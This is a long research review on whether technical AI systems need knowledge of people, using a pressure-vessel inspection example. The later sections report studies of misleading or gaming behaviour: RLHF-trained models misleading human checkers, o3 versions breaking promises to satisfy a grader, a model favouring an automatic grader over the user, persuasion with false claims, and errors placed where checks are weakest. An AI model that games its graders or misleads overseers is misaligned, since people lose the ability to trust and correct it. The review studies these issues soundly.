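A system can also misinterpret the information it has about what people want. One proposed safety rule penalizes an AI for having a large impact on the world. Shah worried that a penalty strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would produce a system that never does anything, because it would treat a small hint about what people want as the complete answer. He thought such rules seem to avoid human models only because the arguments for them are about safety, not usefulness. He thought AI tools with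 formal specifications might be an exception, but expected their usefulness to be limited too. He also doubted that restricted systems would matter much in practice, because someone else could build a more useful system first unless the world coordinated very closely or one developer was far ahead.

This argument is convincing for general assistants, but it moves too quickly from having information about people to understanding them. A system that stores the rule "flag above 1%" has information about the manager, but it can't use this to predict which pages of a report the manager will skip. Fourteen bits is less than a computer normally uses to store two letters of text, but finding the right 14 bits for any request anybody might make takes a substantial model of people. A system with a single job, such as inspecting pressure vessels, could get them from its designers.

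### Writing the request out in full

The designers might replace "flag anything serious" with these rules: "Report any flaw with more than a 1% chance of causing a leak before the next examination. Report it once, to the duty engineer and the manager, within an hour of the scan. Telephone them if the chance of a leak within a week is above 1%." A program could follow them without any representation of what a manager is.

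This reply is weak because people are bad at writing complete instructions, even when they have the full text in front of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study in which paid participants tried to reproduce fully specified instructions through a chat interface. They passed on the whole instruction only 34% of the time.

Language models can fill some of these gaps. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that models did 22.6% worse on average when the prompt left out a requirement, but in 41.1% of cases they met the missing requirement at least 98% of the time. When the researchers removed requirements that developers had written into existing prompts, the models still met 65.2% of them. But the guesses were unstable. When a requirement was missing, performance varied more than twice as much between prompts, and it was almost twice as likely to get worse, or got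 worse by almost twice as much, when developers switched to a newer version of a model. These models had learned from a vast amount of human writing, so a domain-restricted system would presumably guess less well, and its users would have to write down many requirements that users of ordinary models can leave out.

An interface model could write the exact request for them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* mentions a system that rewrites users' instructions to make up for what they left out, which improved the responses. It also mentions a test in which AI agents fixed reported software problems from incomplete descriptions. Asking for more information helped the agents, but they had trouble noticing that anything was missing. A form with a box for each of the seven details avoids this difficulty, because the manager has to fill in all of them once and the system never has to notice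 a gap.

But a form only covers what its designers thought of. Suppose the plant's log shows the same pressure, to the last decimal place, on 30 nights in a row. Somebody has probably copied the figure instead of reading the gauge, and every forecast about the welds depends on that log. A human inspector would consider this serious at once, but the rules above don't cover it because it isn't a flaw in a weld.

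The designers could add a catch-all rule, such as reporting every reading to which the system gave a probability below 1 in 10,000. If the system processes a million readings a month, this rule could produce about 100 reports even when nothing is wrong. A person could look through three or four a day and pick out the serious ones. For a narrow job, then, exact specifications can replace much of the knowledge of people that a system would need to handle an open request, but they take more human time, and the system will still miss some things that a colleague would have caught.

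### Language and social reasoning in the brain

Writing a clear report requires grammar and vocabulary as well as an understanding of the request. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of skill. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, for example that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are", not "is". Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to get things done, which also requires reasoning, knowledge of the world and social understanding.

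Language and social knowledge are largely separate in the human brain. A network of areas, usually on the left side, responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a computer program or think about what somebody else believes. Thinking about other people's beliefs involves a different network. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and handle complicated social situations.

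Aphasia shows that social reasoning can survive without language. A domain-restricted system would need the opposite, good language with little social reasoning. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* comes closer to testing this, with a brain-imaging experiment on 43 people. Participants listened to stories and dialogues about people's thoughts, watched silent films about people's thoughts, or listened to an expository text that didn't mention thoughts. Activity in the theory-of-mind network closely tracked both the stories and the films, but only weakly tracked the expository text. A weld report is an expository text, so people may be able to understand one without thinking much about anyone's mind. The experiment didn't examine how people write such texts, and a good writer may think about readers a great deal.

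The separation is weaker when speakers don't say exactly what they mean. Mahowald and colleagues report that the theory-of-mind network is more active when people interpret jokes, sarcasm, indirect requests and other hints. In an example they borrow from Wittgenstein, "Water!" means one thing when a thirsty person says it in a desert and another when a diner says it to a waiter. The meaning of an instruction like "Flag anything serious" also depends on who says it and in what situation. *Reviving pragmatic theory of theory of mind* cites an analysis of more than a hundred brain-imaging studies that found a significant overlap between theory of mind and pragmatic inference.

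### Disabling parts of a language model

A language model need not be organized like a brain, but researchers can test it more directly by disabling parts of it. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this with six models and 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem came in two versions that differed in one detail and had different answers. For each task, the researchers estimated which artificial neurons contributed most to correct answers. They replaced the activity of the top 0.1% with activity from the other version of the problem and measured how this affected performance on the other tasks.

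Han and colleagues found that interfering with the neurons for one language task reduced accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on tasks in the other three areas by less than 0.5%. Neurons for social reasoning were less specialized. Interfering with them reduced accuracy by 7.9% on other social tasks and 2.0% elsewhere. The language tasks tested grammar and the meanings of single words, so these results are evidence that a model can write correct sentences without relying much on its social neurons, but not that it could still work out what a speaker meant.

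Even for grammar, the findings depend on how researchers measure overlap between tasks. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for the smallest part of a model that could do each task by itself. The parts for different grammar tasks hardly overlapped, so these models didn't seem to contain a single language network. But a part that could do one grammar task did better on other grammar tasks than on reasoning or recalling facts.

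*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 models on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of questions about pragmatic inference, or working out what speakers mean. The correlation between the two scores was 0.68, where 1 would be perfect. Large models tend to do better on everything, so this correlation alone shows little. But after controlling for model size and type of training, theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatic scores better than scores on two general language tests did.

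The researchers then looked for the units that handle theory of mind in 20 of the models. They compared each model's activity on stories that involve a mental state with its activity on similar stories that don't. In one mental-state story, Mia moves Tom's keys while he is out, and the model has to say where he will look for them. In one comparison story, a printed bus timetable is out of date, and the model has to say what the timetable shows. The researchers disabled the units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story, at most 1% of the total. Scores fell on both theory of mind and pragmatic inference, but did not fall by a statistically credible amount on the general language tests.

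This only weakly supports the idea that the two abilities share machinery. Pragmatic scores fell by 0.30 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. That was only 0.07 more than when they disabled the same number of the least relevant units, so most of the damage wasn't specific to the units they had located. General language scores fell by 0.13, but the uncertainty was too large to be sure that pragmatic inference had suffered more. The researchers located units in eight ways, and disabling the units did reliably more damage than the comparison for only three of these. Using stories about what speakers intend, which should have been especially relevant, wasn't one of the three.

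In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) impaired models with a much smaller change. They looked for parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, to which its theory-of-mind answers were especially sensitive. They excluded those that mattered most for predicting ordinary text and replaced the others with an average value. Changing around 0.001% of the parameters lowered average theory-of-mind scores by 6 to 23 points in 13 of 15 models. Most models also got worse at repeating a passage and at MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and understanding. The reported effect is probably exaggerated, because the researchers tried changes of different sizes on each model and reported the most damaging one.

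The parameters affect how a model tracks word positions. The same procedure did no harm in Jamba, a model that handles positions differently. Wu and colleagues therefore seem to have damaged a general mechanism that theory-of-mind questions require, rather than a store of knowledge about people. Similarly, when Tsvilodub and colleagues disabled their theory-of-mind units, scores fell about as much on a test of tracking objects as on the social tests.

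These two results suggest that a system could write clearly without social knowledge, because it can have this machinery without that knowledge. But they also suggest that theory of mind may be hard to keep out. An inspection system has to remember that the crew repaired a weld on Tuesday even though the maintenance record still lists it as cracked, which is the same kind of problem as the old bus timetable. A system that can handle an out-of-date record may need to learn only a little more to handle a person with an out-of-date belief.

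Any conclusion about separate parts also depends on how they are measured. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) disabled six groups of components in a large model, each of which seemed to specialize in a language or a skill. Only the group for Arabic passed all their tests. The group for mathematics looked specialized when they measured the probability the model assigned to correct solutions, but when they measured how many problems the model got right, disabling the group also harmed general reasoning. They didn't test social skills, but a claim to have found social neurons could fail in the same way.

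Developers can also build this separation into a model. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, 2025) divided language models into four parts, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. Removing the social part slightly improved scores on two mathematics tests, while removing the language part made the model much worse on every test. However, the researchers copied all four parts from the same trained model, so the three non-social parts probably still held much of what the original had learned about people.

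### What filtered training data can show

All these experiments start with a model that has already learned about people. They show which parts the model uses, but a system that had never learned about people might learn to write clearly in another way. To test that, researchers have to change the training data. For example, they can train two models of the same design for the same length of time, but remove one kind of text from one model's data. If the models then behave differently, the missing text is the likely cause.

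*Deep Ignorance* (2025) shows how carefully researchers have to match filtered and unfiltered models. A strong filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text so that the filtered models trained on as much text as the unfiltered one, 550 billion tokens. They tested only whether the models could answer single questions, and left out the usual training in following instructions. That suited their purpose, but the results don't show how filtering affects instruction-following.

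Later training can also hide the effect of a filter. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained with and without text about AI, all of which were also trained on extra examples of AI behaving well. The filter made a small difference at first, and the difference shrank after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The risk of hiding a filter's effect is greater for a domain-restricted system, because the later training can itself teach the model about people.

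Rathi and Radford removed medical content from their training data, and Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed information about weapons. Neither group removed what people write about one another and then tested whether the model could still explain a result or follow an instruction. If anyone has run that experiment, it isn't well known.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could test this by training three language models of the same design. The first would learn from ordinary text, and the second from the same text without the parts about people. The third would learn from the ordinary text without an equal amount of unrelated material, such as cooking and sport, to show how much harm comes from reduced variety alone. All three would get the same engineering and mathematics text and the same total amount of text.

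The filter for the second model would need a mild version and a strong one. The mild version would remove psychology, marketing, negotiation and relationship advice. The strong version would also remove fiction, biography, interviews and online discussions, leaving mainly manuals, technical standards, scientific papers and code. If only the strong filter made a difference, the useful knowledge would be what people pick up from ordinary conversation, not facts about psychology. Even the strong filter should leave enough text for learning grammar. Mahowald and colleagues mention a model that learned from about as much language as a child hears and scored 86% on a grammar test on which people score 89%.

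All the models would then learn to follow instructions from the same set of exact technical requests, whose answers a program can mark. Next, the researchers would have to check that the filter had worked. The second model should do clearly worse on theory of mind and pragmatic inference, but about as well as the third on grammar, engineering and keeping track of objects. A good result later on would prove nothing if the model still did well on theory of mind, and neither would a bad result if it could no longer keep track of objects.

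The main experiment would have three parts:

1. **Following requests.** Experts write several hundred complete requests. The models receive each one in full, then with one detail missing, then with most of them missing, and a program counts how many details of the original each model gets right. If social knowledge is only needed to fill gaps, the models should be equally good on complete requests and grow further apart as more details disappear.
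2. **Using a report.** Engineers and managers each read a report without knowing which model wrote it. They choose a date for the repair and say whether anyone needs to look for corrosion. Experts have decided in advance which answers are safe.
3. **Checking a report.** Engineers have ten minutes to decide whether a report's conclusion is right. Half of the reports rest on a calculation in which the researchers have planted an error. The researchers count accepted errors and rejected correct reports separately.

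For the second part, the researchers would use only cases that all the models had solved, so that differences in engineering ability wouldn't affect the comparison. This would leave out the hardest cases, where explanations might matter most.

Each part would run twice, once with the models working alone and once with the same ordinary language model as an interface to all of them. The table shows a possible result of the second part, with invented figures for the share of readers who choose a safe repair date.

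| Model learned from | Working alone | With an interface model |
|---|---|---|
| All the text | 80% | 84% |
| Text without cooking, sport and so on | 79% | 83% |
| Text without the parts about people | 60% | 82% |

Here, removing text about people lowers the score by 19 points more than removing other text does, but by only 1 point more with an interface model. Some part of the system would need to know about readers, but it wouldn't have to be the solver. If the score without text about people or an interface model were 78% instead of 60%, a system could apparently write usable reports with very little knowledge of people. If the score with the interface model were 63% instead of 82%, the interface model couldn't make up for what the solver lacked, perhaps because a solver that knows nothing about readers leaves out facts they need.

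Reliably detecting a difference between 80% and 70% would take about 290 readers per cell of the table, with one answer each. Detecting a difference between 80% and 75% would take nearly 1,100 per cell. The researchers should also train each model several times, since two models trained on the same data can turn out differently.

A much cheaper pilot could use AlKhamissi and colleagues' model. Researchers would have it write reports once with its social part switched on and once with it off, then give both sets to readers. If readers did much worse with the second set, that would be a good reason to pay for the full experiment. If they did equally well, that might be because the other three parts still contained enough knowledge about people.

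## Does knowing the reader make explanations less trustworthy?

A system that has learned about people might write better reports, but it might also be better at getting readers to accept false ones. This concern is a large part of the case for keeping models of people out of technical systems. Researchers have since tested parts of the concern by training models on human approval, paying people to check the results, and measuring what makes an AI persuasive.

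### Training on approval

Many chatbots learn from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes mistakes harder to spot. They used two small models that are old by current standards.

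In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and they could consult the passage. In a programming task, students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own tests.

For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests available.

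After training, people approved more of the models' work, although it was hardly more often correct.

| | Reading, specialized reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

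With the specialized reward, people ended up doing worse than a coin toss. In programming, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the training than before it, so reduced effort doesn't explain the decline there.

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that checkers couldn't follow, so they had to rely on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the checker wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem was clearly laid out and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it failed the checker's first test.

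These figures can replace the invented ones in the earlier example of AI-generated designs, where 10% of designs were good and 90% of the good ones looked good. If training raises the share of bad designs that look good from 29.6% to 47.9%, approval goes from weak evidence to weaker evidence, because the chance that a good-looking design is good falls from 25% to 17%.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, attribute much of the effect to major bugs in the experiment's code. Training cut the passages off so early that the model usually couldn't have known the answer, and the reward model never saw the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for the general reward model and switched to a newer chatbot, accuracy rose along with the reward. The original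 team replied that people in a hurry can't check a long article either. This is true of many managers, but it means the reading task tests what happens when the judge can't see the evidence, not human feedback in general.

The programming result is probably more reliable, because the cuts affected only about 30% of the problems. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that task, and they didn't repeat the human judging for either task.

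### Is the reward to blame?

One reply to Kumar and Garrabrant is that the danger comes from rewarding approval, so a system could safely have a lot of information about its readers if its training rewarded only the truth. Wen and colleagues' experiment gives this some support. They also trained models from the same starting point to give correct answers. These models had as much information about people as the others, but their wrong answers misled people far less often. However, their arguments in the reading task were generally unconvincing, and people often said they were unsure, so rewarding only correct answers didn't teach the models to explain.

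Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied how reward training affects a model's priorities. A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

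They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capability-focused training run with no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers as training went on. Their choices between two parties that didn't grade them changed little. Training had apparently made them more attentive to whatever assigned their scores, not to people's wishes in general.

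A grader can also be a program. In one of the transcripts, a user asks for an odd number, but the model can see that an automatic grader rewards even ones and opts to satisfy the grader. A weld system trained without any text about people could do something similar. If a faulty simulator graded its forecasts, the system might learn the simulator's faults and report the output the simulator would give. Excluding models of people wouldn't prevent this, though it would make the system less able to hide the problem from an engineer.

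The reply doesn't fully succeed, because a system can also mislead people when somebody instructs it to. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants were told to always argue for the right answer, and others for the wrong one. If people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. If they never learned it, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, though Jones and colleagues regard the two as equally persuasive.

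The experiment used questions chosen because people find them hard, so the truth may have more of an advantage on easier ones. But a manager reading about fracture mechanics is in much the same position as these participants. The experiment also shows that an ordinary chatbot can argue convincingly for false answers without being trained to do so. A bad reward or instruction can push a system towards misleading people, and what it has learned about them may enable it to succeed.

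### Which knowledge persuades

Designers could restrict one kind of human model and leave the others, so it matters which kind helps a system persuade people. The largest experiments on persuasion suggest that a user model adds little, although it seems the most threatening kind because a system could use it to predict which argument will work on a particular manager.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, in conversations meant to change their minds. Some models received the person's opinion and their reasons for it. Others were trained on conversations labelled with details such as age and party, or used a reward model that took such details into account. On average, personalization moved people's opinions by an extra 0.43 points on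 a 100-point scale, and no method of personalization added more than one point.

General methods had larger effects. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds and used it to choose each reply. This added 2.32 points for two open models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones, and it made the open models' claims slightly less accurate.

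The number of factual claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how persuasive it was, but the models that made the most claims also tended to be less accurate. Instructing one version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to have made the conversations more persuasive, since telling a model to make up information produced more of them but no significant gain in persuasion.

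Later studies mostly agree. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI instructed to provide information beat ordinary people by 8.2 points and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* reports that personalized advertisements written by language models got no significantly better response on Meta's platforms than generic ones. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) mentions a study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive.

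*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested a case closer to a weld report than political opinions or advertisements are. Its 407 participants first said whether a fictional city should set aside a budget for the risks of a new flood barrier, as experts recommended. An AI assistant then argued against the experts, using the same arguments with everyone. Some participants got explanations with analogies from their own work or hobbies, some got a warm tone with praise and emojis, and some got both or neither. The version with neither was the most persuasive. In every group, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, and tailoring made no detectable difference to this decision. The tailoring was rather crude, since the assistant told people it was basing its explanations on their background.

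A user model can be much more powerful when the listener reasons carefully about incomplete facts. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set up a game in which a persuader wants a listener to choose proposal A. The listener initially prefers C, would choose B if they knew everything, and will choose A only if the persuader reveals certain facts and withholds others. The first listener was a program that ignored rhetoric and chose whatever best fitted its values and the facts it had. When persuaders could see what the program knew and valued, o3 succeeded 65% of the time and people 22%. When they had to find this out by asking, o3 succeeded only 6% of the time and people 29%.

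When people took the program's role as listener, o3 persuaded them 51% of the time even when it had to ask questions, compared with 34% for human persuaders. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without working out what they think, perhaps through rhetoric. In the game with the program, o3 also revealed about twice as many facts as people did, while asking fewer questions.

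The risk therefore seems to come more from general knowledge of what sounds right than from knowledge of the individual. This makes the small user model that an inspection system might build by quizzing an engineer less worrying. Domain-restricted systems could still be a concern, because if people are persuaded by a large number of relevant facts, a system with extensive information about steel already has much of what it needs to persuade them, however little information it has about managers. Knowledge of the individual becomes a greater risk when a system has an accurate model of its reader and also selects which facts the reader gets, as an inspection system would. Such a system could lead a careful engineer to the wrong conclusion using only true statements.

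### When a loyal assistant withholds information

Leaving things out isn't always a sign of bad intent. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied a mathematical model in which a person and an AI assistant want exactly the same outcome. Only the person knows at first what that outcome is, and neither can see everything that is going on. The assistant "interferes" if it gives the person less information than it could have given them with no other effect on the world. Emmons and colleagues proved that even the best possible assistant sometimes has to do this, and they found three reasons:

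- The assistant knows something it can't say. Suppose a person is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on their computer. If all it can do is remove items from the list, it should remove the versions that won't work.
- The assistant needs to learn what the person wants. It might disguise one of two similar options as something quite different, to see which the person picks, and use the answer in later decisions.
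- The person makes more mistakes when they have more information.

The third reason is easiest to see with numbers. One of two settings for a computer command is worth 0, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so its value is 4 on average. The person chooses each setting with a probability proportional to e raised to its expected value, which means that they make more mistakes when the options are close. With the summary, they can expect

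4 × e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93.

With the manual, they can expect

½ × [1 × e / (e + 1)] + ½ × [7 × e⁷ / (e⁷ + 1)] ≈ 3.86.

The assistant should therefore hide the manual, though it gains very little by doing so.

The first reason disappears if the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, or if it can effortlessly tell them everything in terms they understand. The second disappears if both can communicate freely, because the assistant can then ask. The third remains as long as extra information leads the person into mistakes, however well the two communicate. Real conversations take time and cause misunderstandings, so Emmons and colleagues expect the first two reasons to matter in practice too.

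They call this behaviour interference rather than deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still draw correct conclusions. If the person knows that the assistant removes only versions that won't work, they learn more from the shortened list than from the full one. The same is true of a weld report that omits the fracture mechanics under a published rule. Without such a rule, the manager can't tell whether the system omitted a figure to prevent confusion or to avoid an unwelcome shutdown. An assistant that knows how its readers go wrong has more good reasons to leave things out, which makes the bad omissions harder to recognize.

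### Misleading by accident

A system that can't foresee misreadings will also mislead people. The system that only ever writes "cracks" makes the engineer underestimate the chance of corrosion, although its training never rewarded this. A manager who mistakes 600 cycles for a safe allowance is in as much danger as one whose system played down the risk to please them.

Accidental errors are easier to find than errors that training has rewarded. They don't depend on who is checking, so they turn up in tests as often as in real use. Rewarded errors tend to collect where the checks are weakest. Suppose 10% of reports mislead their readers, and engineers reinspect 20 vessels and compare what they find with what the readers had concluded. If the errors are accidental, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the engineers always choose vessels that are easy to reach, and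 the system has learned to mislead only about the others, the chance is zero. If the engineers instead choose vessels at random after the reports are finished, the chance is again about 88%, whatever the system has learned about them.

Looking inside the system is less dependable. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than guessing on the researchers' own model, which had learned to mislead from ordinary-looking rewards. That model may have had no plan to deceive for the probe to detect. Training had favoured whatever got past the checks, so the misleading behaviour falls somewhere between accident and intent.

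Accidental errors are also easier to fix. Once somebody notices that readers misinterpret "cracks", changing the report's template will correct the problem, and the system has no incentive to find another way to mislead. With a system that seeks reward, Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only teach it what graders penalize in that setting. It could then behave well in later tests for the wrong reason.

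Errors that are easy to detect can still do harm if people find them too late. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned to distrust a bad adviser when they were told the right answer after every conversation, but a manager who schedules a repair for cycle 590 may get no feedback until the weld cracks. Developers can deal with many accidental errors beforehand by giving managers reports on old vessels whose fate is known and asking when they would repair them. This trial is weaker evidence about a system that has learned to please its graders, because the system may recognize the old cases as a test.
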